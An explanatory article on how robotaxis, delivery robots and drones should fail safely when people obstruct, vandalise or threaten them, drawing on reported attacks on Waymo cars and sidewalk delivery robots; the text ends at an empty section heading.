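# How robotaxis, delivery robots and drones should fail when people attack them

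## What failing safely means when the fault is a person

Robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots and delivery drones carry people or goods through public places with no driver or pilot on board. Their designers expect parts to break and strangers to get in the way, and usually make the machines stop in either case. In January 2026 a man crossed in front of a San Francisco robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, then doubled back, punched its windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside. The car would not drive with him so close, and it stayed there for about six minutes until he moved away, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026).

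Nothing in the car had broken. It treated the man as it would treat any pedestrian, which is what almost any other pedestrian would have wanted. Engineers have fairly precise terms for failing safely, but they developed them mainly for broken parts, and the terms don't fit a hostile man at the window well.

### The vocabulary of failure

A safe state is the condition designers want a machine to enter when it cannot safely continue its task. A fail-safe machine enters this state after a fault, usually by stopping. A fail-operational machine keeps performing its essential function after a fault. Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, so that the ones that protect people last longest.

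Those are working definitions, and engineers have not always agreed on them. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found many papers on automated driving that used the terms without defining them. They proposed a stricter scheme, which scores a system's operability o(f) under a combination of faults f. The score is 1 if the system is safe and working, 0 if it is safe but has stopped working, and −1 otherwise. A system that scores 0 is fail-safe, and one that scores −1 is fail-unsafe. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it performs as well as before and "fail-degraded" if it performs less well. Other engineers call a machine fail-operational even if it performs less well, and that looser sense is more useful for a robot that someone has attacked.

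What the terms mean in practice depends on the machine:

| | Robotaxi | Sidewalk robot | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Parked out of traffic with hazard lights on | Standing still at the edge of the pavement | On the ground, rotors off, away from people |
| Fail-safe | A computer fails, so the car pulls over | A wheel motor seizes, so the robot brakes and waits for collection | The battery runs low, so the drone lands at a clear spot |
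| Fail-operational | A backup computer takes over and the trip goes on | The robot loses a camera and finishes its delivery with the others | The drone loses satellite positioning and navigates by camera |
| Graceful degradation | The car gives up speed, then the trip, but keeps its brakes, lights and the rider's phone line | The robot gives up the delivery, then movement, but keeps its lights and location signal | The drone gives up the delivery, then its route, but keeps enough control to come down slowly |

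Unlike a robotaxi or a delivery robot, a drone falls if it simply switches off. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, draws a similar contrast between a house robot mistreated by its user, which might do best to halt and wait, and a flying robot attacked through its satellite positioning, which may need to keep navigating. Even "slow down" is ambiguous. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expecting the Unexpected* that it means reducing speed for a car on a highway but may mean stopping completely for a robot on a factory floor.

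For road vehicles, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated driving system may bring a vehicle "to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle can stop in its lane, leave traffic or return to the depot. In one of SAE's examples, a car whose main power fails uses a backup supply to reach a minimal risk condition. In another, the car turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. UN regulators adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Drafting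 notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, give similar end states, with the parking brake on.

Minimal risk is only the least risk available at that moment, and Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that it may still be too much. A shoulder that was a sensible place to stop can become a bad one as traffic changes. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. Under that study's assumptions, simply braking was unsafe. A blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that the term is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the stop a system can reach or the one it should reach.

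At this point, a person elsewhere may get involved through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the person offers information or advice, which the vehicle may accept or reject, while the automated driving system still does all the driving. In remote driving, the person directly controls the vehicle's motion. A rider who begs a support line to "just drive" is asking for remote driving, which a company that offers only remote assistance cannot provide.

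Under J3016, the fallback that ends in a minimal risk condition begins when a system fails or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. Neither had obviously happened while the man was at the car's window in San Francisco. On a strict reading, the car spent those six minutes driving normally, because it was waiting for a pedestrian to clear its path. Stolte and colleagues' test gives an equally odd answer. The test is whether the *system* poses an unreasonable risk, and a stationary car with locked doors poses very little. The danger came from outside the car, so the test does not count it. "Immobilisation" is a plainer and more useful term here. It means any state in which a machine cannot or will not move, whether it is damaged or only obstructed.

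### Faults and adversaries

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The list includes flash ice, landslides, cyber attacks and violent passengers, but not a person attacking the car from outside. They don't claim the list is complete, and it has a catch-all for events "beyond imagination", but people had been attacking robotaxis for years when they wrote it. Alexis had already remarked in 2020 that the literature dealt less often with attacks on robots, and he treated resilience to attack separately from resilience to internal faults.

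There is a good mathematical reason for the separate heading. A random fault has a frequency. Engineers can estimate how often a camera dies or a motor seizes, multiply by the harm that would follow, and put their effort where the product is largest. In its simplest form the total risk is a sum over all the fault combinations:

R = Σ p(f) · h(f)

Here p(f) is how often the combination f occurs, and h(f) is the harm that results once the machine has responded to it. A terrible outcome with a tiny p(f) hardly changes the total, so a designer with a limited budget can reasonably ignore it. This reasoning fails when there is an attacker, meaning a person who deliberately obstructs, damages or threatens a machine or the people in it, because the attacker chooses f. Several cameras rarely go dark in the same second by accident, for example, but vandalism can easily cause this. The designer then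 needs to consider the largest h(f) among the combinations the attacker can cause.

Stolte and colleagues note that automotive engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. A machine with 20 parts that can each fail has 20 possible single faults, 190 possible pairs and a little over a million possible combinations in all. Most of these will never occur by chance. But a label such as fail-safe holds only for the combinations that the designers have covered, and one uncovered combination is enough to make it false for the whole machine. Marron and colleagues point out that attackers look for vulnerabilities, which are by definition things the developers did not prepare for.

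Backup components also give less protection than they seem to. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry's experience that extra copies of a component do not, on their own, make failure extremely unlikely. The copies have to differ in design, because a single cause, such as a man with a hammer, can disable several identical ones at once.

An attacker may not need a fault at all. The San Francisco attacker picked or stumbled on the situation that the safety response handled worst, even though the response was working as designed, and he controlled how long it lasted. Kröger and Brettin quote an EU rule under which a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or a human operator, confirm that the cause has gone. That is sensible for a power failure, but when the cause is a person, he decides when the stop ends. Unlike a mechanical fault, he may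 also come back because the attack worked or because he enjoyed it. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe one man has egged Waymo cars around 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026.

Still, few attackers plan carefully. Doug Fulop, one of the passengers in the January attack, thought the man was overcome with anger at the car. A teenager who kicks a delivery robot has not searched through combinations of faults to find the worst one. The worst case is therefore an upper limit on the harm, but a poor prediction of what most attacks will do. Stopping a robotaxi, however, takes no planning, because anyone who has watched one wait at a crossing knows that it stops for people in front of it.

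### What attacks do, and to whom

It makes sense to sort attacks by their effect, because a machine may sense what is happening to it but is very unlikely to sense why. Obstruction is the mildest, since it leaves the machine intact but with no room to move. Blinding takes away its view. The Star reports that a San Francisco man tried to do this in 2024 by covering the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside. Damage includes slashed tyres, smashed windows and broken rotors. Fire is a separate category because it endangers everyone nearby and can trap passengers in a locked car that would otherwise protect them. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown broke a Waymo's windows and set off fireworks inside it, which burned the car, as Mollman (2024) reported. Theft may take the cargo, a part or the whole machine, and is a bigger worry for a robot that two people can lift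 than for a car.

People can threaten a robotaxi's occupants without damaging the car. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a video in which a man tried the door of a stopped car, knocked on the window, briefly waved a knife and walked away.

A single attack can go from obstruction to damage and a threat to an occupant. In May 2026 two men reportedly stopped a Waymo at a San Francisco junction by standing in its way and holding its bumper, then smashed the windows and climbed on it with a passenger, Sherman Watson, inside. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* records that he reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Waiting is the right response to obstruction, but it is much harder to defend once the windows are broken.

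Riders like Watson are the people most obviously at risk, because they are shut in a vehicle they cannot drive. The attacker is at risk too. A car that moves while someone is holding its bumper can kill him, though his offence up to then may have been petty, or he may have committed none. A machine that acts on a false alarm uses its defences against someone who was crossing the road, or drunk, or trying to warn the rider about something.

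Bystanders include anyone nearby who is not using the machine. Some become attackers, but most do not. In the January attack, some cheered the man on, which happened to distract him long enough for the car to get away. Uninvolved bystanders may be standing in the path of a fleeing car or a falling drone. Other road users can hit a vehicle that has stopped in their lane, or swerve to avoid it. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews have to approach the machine or get past it. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that a Waymo on its way to collect a rider blocked an ambulance heading for a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. That car had not been attacked, and one that an attacker had immobilised would be harder to move.

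The machine and its cargo come after all of these people. Engineering usage already leans this way, since ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines "harm" as injury to people and excludes damage to property. The ranking matters most for delivery robots and drones because they carry no rider, and protecting a rider is the strongest reason anyone could give for putting a person outside at risk.

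Designers are therefore trying to protect the machine and the people using it, avoid harming people outside it, and keep its useful functions running. During an attack, these aims conflict. Driving off may save the rider but run over the man at the bumper. Shutting down the power may make a burning car safer for firefighters but also cut off the rider's call for help. Marron and colleagues suggest building in general rules such as "when under attack, find shelter", together with a standing responsibility for passengers' safety, but such a rule doesn't settle what to do about someone standing between the car and the shelter. Kröger and Brettin describe a milder form of the conflict, in which a remote operator may have to choose between leaving a vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

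People who have thought about this choice favour four responses. The machine can stay put, with any doors locked, and wait for the attacker to lose interest or for help to arrive. It can move away, if it can do so without hitting anyone. It can deter attackers by recording them, sounding an alarm and making prosecution more likely. Or its operator can seek residents' consent before deploying it, and keep it out of areas where they refuse.

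## Attacks on robotaxis and what the cars did

Robotaxis have nearly always stayed put when people attacked them. Public information about the outcomes comes mostly from news reports, riders' videos and police statements, and nearly all of it concerns Waymo. Officials suspended the licence of Waymo's San Francisco rival Cruise, a General Motors company, in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, as Mollman recounts in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (2024).

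### Test vans and traffic cones

Waymo began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, near Phoenix, in 2017. People attacked them nearly two dozen times over the next two years, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, which reprints a New York Times report. One October day, a man came out of a park, slashed the tyre of a van idling at a junction and disappeared on foot. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* describes other people who threw rocks at the vans or swerved towards them, and one who pointed a gun. Futurism also reported shouting matches and egg-throwing in and around Phoenix, some of it by a man who drove around in a black car.

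All the vans in Chandler had backup drivers behind the wheel, so we can learn little from these attacks about how a car behaves on its own. A backup driver could drive away, or get out and shout. Stern expected people to be bolder once they believed nobody was inside.

By 2023 driverless cars were common in San Francisco. That July, Safe Street Rebel, a group campaigning against their expansion, posted a video of a nonviolent protest. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes how the group's members immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group reportedly got the idea by chance, after some members saw a car with a cone on its bonnet that seemed to be out of action. Stern mentions a 2013 article in which the motoring writer Jason Torchinsky had already suggested that people might trap driverless cars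 with cones or by standing in the way.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the method "delightfully low-tech", and readers commenting on his *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023) argued about whether it exposed a flaw. Brad Templeton thought it was closer to a feature, since companies had designed these early cars to stop if anything seemed wrong. Clive Robinson answered that a human driver could get out, remove the cone and know that it was safe to leave, while the car could do none of this. Both points seem right. A car shouldn't set off with a large object blocking its view, but these cars had no way to get moving again on their own and sat in the road until somebody came to help.

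Around this time, a man with a hatchet also chased several Cruise cars around San Francisco, sometimes with passengers inside, according to *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025).

### Empty cars

The Waymo that burned in Chinatown on 10 February 2024 was empty, and nobody was hurt. Lunar New Year crowds had filled the street, and roughly a dozen people took part in the attack. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* puts the start of the attack just before 9 p.m. and the fire crew's arrival at 9:03. By then the car was so badly damaged that the crew reportedly had trouble telling whether it was a Waymo or one from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Neither Popular Science nor Mollman describes the car trying to leave, and with people packed around it, it probably had nowhere to go.

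The car went from intact to burning in a few minutes, and although firefighters came very quickly, they were too late to save it. A rider would have had the same few minutes to decide whether to get out into the crowd.

Three weeks later, in Los Angeles, a Waymo had just dropped off a passenger when a man climbed into the driver's seat and tried to put the car into drive, according to the LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). The controls did not respond. A Waymo employee told him through the car's communication system to get out, and when he ignored this the employee called the police, who arrested him. Stern had imagined almost the same scene years earlier, including the voice telling the intruder to leave. Staying put worked here because the man wanted the car to move, but most attackers want it to stay still or don't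 care whether it moves.

In January 2025 a crowd in the Beverly Grove neighbourhood of Los Angeles wrecked another empty Waymo, which had stopped at a red light at about 4 a.m. The attackers shattered the windows and tore off doors, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*. Police told the Los Angeles Times that nobody was hurt (*Group vandalizes Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles' Beverly Grove neighborhood, police say*, 2025).

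Waymo lost several cars that June during protests in downtown Los Angeles against federal immigration raids. People climbed on the cars, smashed their windscreens and set some on fire. A company spokesperson told LAist that protesters had vandalised five cars over the weekend, and Mathews later put the number at six or more. Some had been dropping off passengers nearby, and Waymo said it had no reason to think that anyone had targeted its cars specifically. All the riders had got out before the attacks began, and no riders or employees were hurt.

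After the fires, Waymo pulled its cars out of downtown and stopped serving the area, while continuing to operate in the rest of the city. This fleet-wide avoidance didn't require any car to judge whether a person nearby was hostile. A company watching the news on the Saturday could perhaps have done it sooner, but that would have stranded people trying to get home from the protests.

A crowd in San Francisco's Marina District did less harm in 2025, when it immobilised three empty Waymos at a junction at around 2 a.m. Gizmodo's *People Are Backflipping Off of Waymo's Robotaxis* describes men sitting on the cars, gesturing at their sensors and doing backflips off them while dozens of people watched. There was no visible damage, but Selika Josiah Talbott, an adviser on the regulation of automated vehicles, pointed out that one of the men could have landed on his head. A police officer eventually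 moved people aside so that a car could leave, and Talbott noticed that it still set off hesitantly, with people close by.

Early in the afternoon of 11 July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and pulled equipment off its roof. Somebody called the police, who arrested him, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

### Cars with riders inside

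Videos of people harassing robotaxi riders began to spread in the autumn of 2024. One posted on X on 24 September showed a man and his dog in the passenger seat while graffiti writers surrounded the car and drew on it with paint pens. In another, men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. The bystander who filmed it told Gazetteer SF that the women inside got out in response and were then locked out of the car while the men were still there.

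The car was also already stopped, at a traffic light at Market and Sanchez streets, when a man waved a knife at its rider late that year. The rider later wrote on Reddit that the scariest part was having no driver who "could have just floored the gas". Gazetteer SF looked for reports of violent assaults on robotaxi passengers, or robberies, and found none at the time.

In 2024, Amina Green, a San Francisco technologist and writer, filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and harassed her. The car waited for them to move. Green later wrote that she had felt "like a sitting duck", but she still thought Waymo safer than ordinary ride-hailing, The Star reports, because she had been in cars whose drivers watched YouTube at the wheel or made her uncomfortable in other ways. A car that handles attacks badly may still be the better choice for a passenger who considers all the risks of getting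 home.

Anders Sorman-Nilsson, who writes and speaks about technology, came to a similar view after a more threatening encounter. In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. The car did not move, and the men rode away after about five minutes.

Sorman-Nilsson said he had felt safe throughout. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet, and he was reassured that the cameras were recording the men. Of all the attacks on record, this one best supports having the car wait. But his safety depended on the windows holding, and The Star's account gives no sign that the men seriously tried to break them.

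On the afternoon of 11 August 2025, a man walked up to a Waymo with a passenger inside, shouted incoherently and stamped on the windscreen about five times, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. He then allegedly jumped on it with both feet and caved it in. Prosecutors also linked him to attacks on other Waymos.

Doug Fulop was riding home from a night out in January 2026 when the man described in the previous section attacked his car. The man shouted that Fulop and the two people with him were giving money to a robot. They called 911 and then Waymo's support line. Support staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing close to it, and that the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The software does not let riders take over the driving, and Fulop didn't think it was safe to run because the man was making threats and trying to open the doors.

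The passengers were unhurt when the car got away after six minutes, which Fulop put down partly to luck, because the man had spread his blows over several windows. Fulop was sure that a window would have broken if the man had kept hitting the same one. This was a frightened passenger's guess about toughened glass, but it is hard to dismiss given the windscreen caved in the previous August. The rest of his account is unusually well supported, because the New York Times checked it against a police report. Waymo called the episode unfortunate but a "rare occurrence", and said that its support team had stayed on the phone throughout.

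Fulop stopped using the service for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the policy changed. Sorman-Nilsson was reassured, although his car had behaved the same way for about as long. The men around his car apparently wanted his wallet, and a locked door is good protection against robbery but much weaker protection against someone who says he has come to kill the passengers. Neither car had any evident way to distinguish the two threats.

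Late on the night of 9 May 2026, two people attacked Sherman Watson's Waymo after it stopped at a light at Pierce and Lombard streets, in the Marina District. Watson was in the front passenger seat. After one of the attackers grabbed the bumper, the car did not move again. Watson asked the support line to move it, but the staff declined, according to the AI Incident Database. He could not sound the horn. The windscreen shattered in front of him, and he believed he was going to die.

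Watson said the attack lasted about ten minutes, Barmann reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). He had no reported physical injury apart from the possible cut. Barmann and the database both relied on a single San Francisco Chronicle story, in which Watson described the attack, and neither records what ended it. The car's cameras would have filmed the attack, but Waymo refused to give Watson the footage.

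Even on the barest version of events, the car did at the end of the attack what it had done at the start.

### Eggs in Denver

The most persistent attacker in the record, a man in Denver, has hurt nobody. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), drawing on news reports of a police file, describes how he stops his car in front of Waymo's cars, sets out traffic cones around them so that they can't leave, and throws eggs at them. Sometimes he stays in his own car, and afterward he drives away.

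*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man trapped Waymo cars with traffic cones, striking seven times in October alone. The attacks had been going on for about three months when Stumpf wrote about them on 3 December, and the man had not been identified. Waymo had to take the cars out of service for a while and spent about $2,000 on cleaning. None of the published accounts mentions a rider.

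The method combines the San Francisco cone protest with the Phoenix eggings, and the cars responded as they had in 2023. A few cones in the road still stop them, despite any changes engineers have made in the three years since. This is unsurprising, because a car that drove through cones would be dangerous at roadworks.

### How often it happens

Nobody has published a reliable rate of attacks on robotaxis, although Waymo's mileage is public. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. Stumpf gives the current pace as 4 million miles a week. Waymo's passengers took 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, and no national rule in the United States requires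 them to.

The number of attacks is much less certain. Two of the attacks described above, Sorman-Nilsson's and the one with the caved-in windscreen, happened in 2025 to cars with riders inside. Dividing the year's trips by two gives one attack in 7.5 million trips, and if there were really ten times as many attacks, the rate would be one in 750,000. Neither figure is an estimate, because nobody knows how many attacks went unreported, but both suggest that Waymo's "rare occurrence" is a reasonable description of the risk on any one trip. Even if that risk had stayed constant, the company as a whole would have had three times as many attacks in 2025 as in 2024, because it provided three times as many trips. Phil Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Gazetteer SF in 2024 that rider safety was "a scaling issue", which would become more pressing as fleets grew from 100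 cars to 1,000 and then 10,000.

Companies appear to have no general duty to report attacks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles collects reports of collisions, but a man standing in front of a car and banging on its window is not a collision in the ordinary sense. The crash reports are also patchy. The Frisc found that Waymo told the department about running over a vacuum cleaner and about an encounter with a raccoon, but not about a six-car crash in January 2025 that damaged a Waymo and killed a person in another car.

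Police records are little better. San Francisco police filed the attack on Watson as "malicious mischief", which doesn't show that a man was inside the car. When Mathews asked the Los Angeles police about the cars burned in June 2025, the department referred her to Waymo and said it did not know whether anyone had filed a report. In Denver, Waymo counted at least 30 eggings but had reported only seven to the police, and prosecutors said they didn't believe a crime had taken place. The Denver count shows that Waymo can track attacks when it chooses to, and it could probably use its cameras and support line records to produce a decent national figure.

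Most of the other cases became public because somebody filmed them or knew how to interest a reporter. Green, Sorman-Nilsson and Fulop all work in technology or write about it. Riders without that kind of audience may have told only their families. Minor incidents, such as a drunk leaning on a bonnet for 20 seconds, are also less likely to attract attention. The public record probably understates the number of attacks and overstates how serious they typically are.

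A rate per mile would also be misleading because a few people account for so many of the incidents. In 2024, San Francisco prosecutors charged one person with slashing the tyres of Waymos on 17 occasions, according to KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings*. If the Denver egg-thrower moved to another city, Denver's rate might fall almost to zero, even though its streets and robotaxis would be the same.

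### How the attacks ended

These counts are too poor to support a percentage for each kind of outcome. Where the outcome is known, it tended to depend on whether anyone was riding in the car.

| What ended the attack | Riders inside | No riders reported |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker left | Man with a knife, 2024; men on e-bikes, May 2025 | Tyre slashing in Chandler; Denver eggings, 2026 |
| The car found a gap | Fulop's ride, January 2026 | None |
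| Help arrived | None | Attempted theft, March 2024; Marina District crowd, 2025; East Hollywood, July 2026 |

Fulop's car found a gap to drive through only because the attacker wandered off towards the people cheering him. He had almost as much control over when the attack ended as the men on e-bikes, who chose when to ride away. No car in these accounts made a gap for itself, for instance by backing up. A rider's safety therefore depended on how long the attacker stayed interested and how long the glass lasted. No rider in these cases suffered a serious physical injury, but the glass broke before the attacker lost interest in Watson's case and in that of the passenger whose windscreen caved in.

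Police or other helpers ended some attacks on cars without riders, but none on cars with riders. With so few cases, this may be chance. Attacks on cars with riders may also end before help can arrive. The attacks on Sorman-Nilsson, Fulop and Watson lasted roughly five, six and ten minutes. Fulop called 911 during the attack, and the police reached him shortly after his car had driven away. People who climb on an empty car to entertain a crowd, by contrast, seem willing to stay until an officer arrives.

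## Attacks on delivery robots and other ground robots

In 2015, two years before Waymo's vans reached Chandler, someone in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that travelled by hitching lifts from strangers. It had already crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Two weeks into its American trip, it turned up near Elfreth's Alley with its head and arms torn off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots*. In 2017, someone smeared barbecue sauce and faeces on a Knightscope K5, a security robot that patrolled San Francisco's Mission District, according to *Americans are unleashing their anger on food-delivery robots* (2026), an Economist article reprinted by Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews.

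Those machines were curiosities, but delivery robots are now common in many cities. Serve Robotics had about 100 at the start of 2025 and 2,000 a year later. Starship Technologies also has about 2,000, and Coco Robotics has 1,000. *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Serve alone was working in 44 American cities by the end of March 2026. Most of these robots are about the size of a picnic cooler and carry takeaway meals along the pavement.

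### What people have done to them

Some of the best records come from Chicago, where Serve and Coco operate under a pilot programme and report safety incidents to the city. The records list a Coco robot "recovered" from a canal in July 2025 and three Serve robots "flipped" that December. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that two of the three Serve robots were standing still and the third was on its way to a customer. The article counts the canal case as an apparent attack, but nobody has explained how the robot got into the water, and it could have driven in. In March 2026, one robot from each company broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter on their own.

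Also in December 2025, two men in Leeds threw a delivery robot into a bush, according to Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*. In Sheffield the following spring, vandals covered two Starship robots in graffiti that read "off our streets".

Uber Eats delivery robots made by Avride arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026. Within days, a pedestrian sat on one during a delivery, and someone else scrawled "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Later that month, two people kicked a robot twice near a parking garage, and the second kick knocked it over. They then put it back on its wheels, according to Chebanenko (2026), in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*. A witness told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this happened at around midnight, two hours after the robots were supposed to be off the streets (*Philadelphians are messing with Uber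 Eats delivery robots*, 2026).

Other attackers were more determined. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded on it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, and the video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026).

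Blocking a robot takes even less effort than kicking it. Near Independence Hall in Philadelphia, a group of schoolchildren surrounded a robot and shouted "clanker", an insult borrowed from Star Wars. The robot stopped and didn't move until a passer-by shooed the children away. In October 2026, Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor who had made a habit of standing in front of the robots (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*).

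Obstruction can also be accidental. In 2022 a UCLA professor photographed a queue of Starship robots stuck behind a pile of discarded electric scooters, and bystanders who moved the scooters grew irritated when the robots didn't react, according to The Star's *Kicks pranks dog pee the hard life of food delivery robots* (2022).

Thieves seem to be rarer than vandals. In the summer of 2023, two men tried to load a Serve robot into a truck in Los Angeles in daylight. The robot got away on its own, and police used its footage to identify the men, who were convicted. According to The Star's *Food delivery robots are defending themselves with video footage* (2023), this was apparently the first attempt to steal a robot of this type.

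### How a delivery robot fails

A delivery robot first responds to an attacker as a robotaxi does, by slowing down or stopping. Serve Robotics states in its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual filing with US regulators for 2025, that it programs its robots to slow down or stop if a pedestrian approaches from any direction. Avride told Chebanenko that its robots usually just stop and wait, then carry on once people leave them alone, and that most people lose interest "within a minute or so".

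If one of Serve's remote supervisors gives a command that would cause a collision, the robot is designed to override it and brake. The company introduced this feature to catch supervisors' mistakes, but it should also prevent a supervisor from deliberately driving the robot into people surrounding it.

If a robot does hit someone, its low mass and speed limit the damage. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed:

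E = ½mv²

A two-tonne car at 25 mph has 1,000 times the energy of a 50 kg robot at 5 mph, because it has 40 times the mass and five times the speed. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2024 makes a similar comparison and puts the ratio at over 1,000. But the ratio depends heavily on the robot's speed. Avride's and Coco's robots reach about 5 mph, while Serve's newest model can reach 11 mph. At that speed, the same 50 kg robot would have nearly five times as much energy, and the ratio would fall to about 200. Serve's filing for 2025 makes the comparison with cars but doesn't give a number.

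Low mass also makes the robots easy to knock over, and a robot on its side is stuck. In downtown Los Angeles, a pedestrian named Jag Gonzalez found one face down and stood it up, as he had done for other robots. Three hours later he saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner.

Detecting a fall is easier than recovering from one. A robot can detect that it is no longer upright with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The term appears in the glossary of Serve's 2024 filing. The Chicago records also suggest that robots can detect falls, since they distinguish the robot that was making a delivery when someone flipped it from the two that were parked. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, says in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that the robots are "built to handle being kicked over". This presumably means that they survive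 the fall, because they still need somebody to pick them up.

Harder blows can cut a robot's power. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them completely if their power, electronics or computer fails. The company says that some competitors rely on electronic brakes, which may not work in those conditions. A mechanical brake would keep a disabled robot from rolling down a hill into traffic, but it probably also makes the robot harder for a passer-by to push out of the way.

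The food stays under a locked lid, which on Serve's robots opens only through the delivery app or with a code. That should stop a casual thief, though Wilkins describes a video of a robot that somebody had cracked open and left on a Los Angeles pavement. Serve's outdoor robots also have an alarm and location tracking. Coco's robots have an alarm too, and the company's operations manager, Jonathan Boeri, told Semafor that it "tends to deter tampering". He gave no figures, and the alarm can't have deterred the influencers who filmed themselves beating up a Coco robot in Los Angeles.

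Remote staff can then look through the cameras and decide what to do. Starship's "remote assistants" can operate its robots directly, so they would be called remote drivers if the robots were cars. They work from low-resolution video that hides people's identities, according to Starship Technologies' *What can we help you with?*. This protects bystanders' privacy but may also make an attacker harder to recognise. Serve warns in its 2024 filing that the data networks used for remote supervision often fail or slow down, so a human may not be available at the right moment.

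If the robot still can't move, someone has to fetch it. Serve sends a nearby employee to repair or return a damaged robot. Coco said that after its bus shelter crash, staff immediately responded, retrieved the robot and cleared the area. Starship has "robot rescuers", according to a company statement quoted by a forum user. Passers-by often reach the robot before staff do. In Philadelphia, the people who had kicked the robot over then rescued it.

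### What a disabled robot leaves on the pavement

A delivery robot that stops on the pavement obstructs people on foot and in wheelchairs, some of whom can't easily go round it, whereas a robotaxi that stops in its lane mainly obstructs other vehicles. According to Failure First's blog post *Sidewalk robots vs people who need sidewalks*, a standard American pavement is 5 feet wide, a Serve robot is about 2 feet wide and a motorised wheelchair needs about 3 feet. A wheelchair user could just get past a robot parked tight against one edge, but a robot stopped in the middle would leave only 18 inches on each side. Many pavements are narrower than the standard, and a robot lying across the pavement would block more of it.

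A robot that has stopped working can't move aside when someone needs to pass. Serve acknowledges in its 2025 filing that its robots may obstruct people who use wheelchairs or canes, and that incidents involving disabled people have led some places to ban or restrict delivery robots. A robot that has lost power also can't warn blind pedestrians that it is there. Their canes may touch the robot's body but miss a flag or an open lid at chest height.

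Sighted people trip over robots too. A 33-year-old Chicago man fell over a Serve robot while running for a bus in the autumn of 2025 and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said the man had walked away with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim on his behalf. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone among the harms connected with delivery robots. Nobody has linked either accident to an attack, but vandals can leave a robot where its software would never park it, such as on its side at the bottom of a kerb ramp.

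A damaged battery is harder to spot. Lithium-ion cells can short-circuit and catch fire after being crushed or soaked, sometimes hours later. None of the accounts of these attacks includes a battery fire, and the risk from any one kick is probably small. But Serve's robots return to a central depot each night to recharge, so a technician should check any robot that has been slammed on the pavement or pulled out of a canal before it is plugged in beside the others.

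### What the companies count and report

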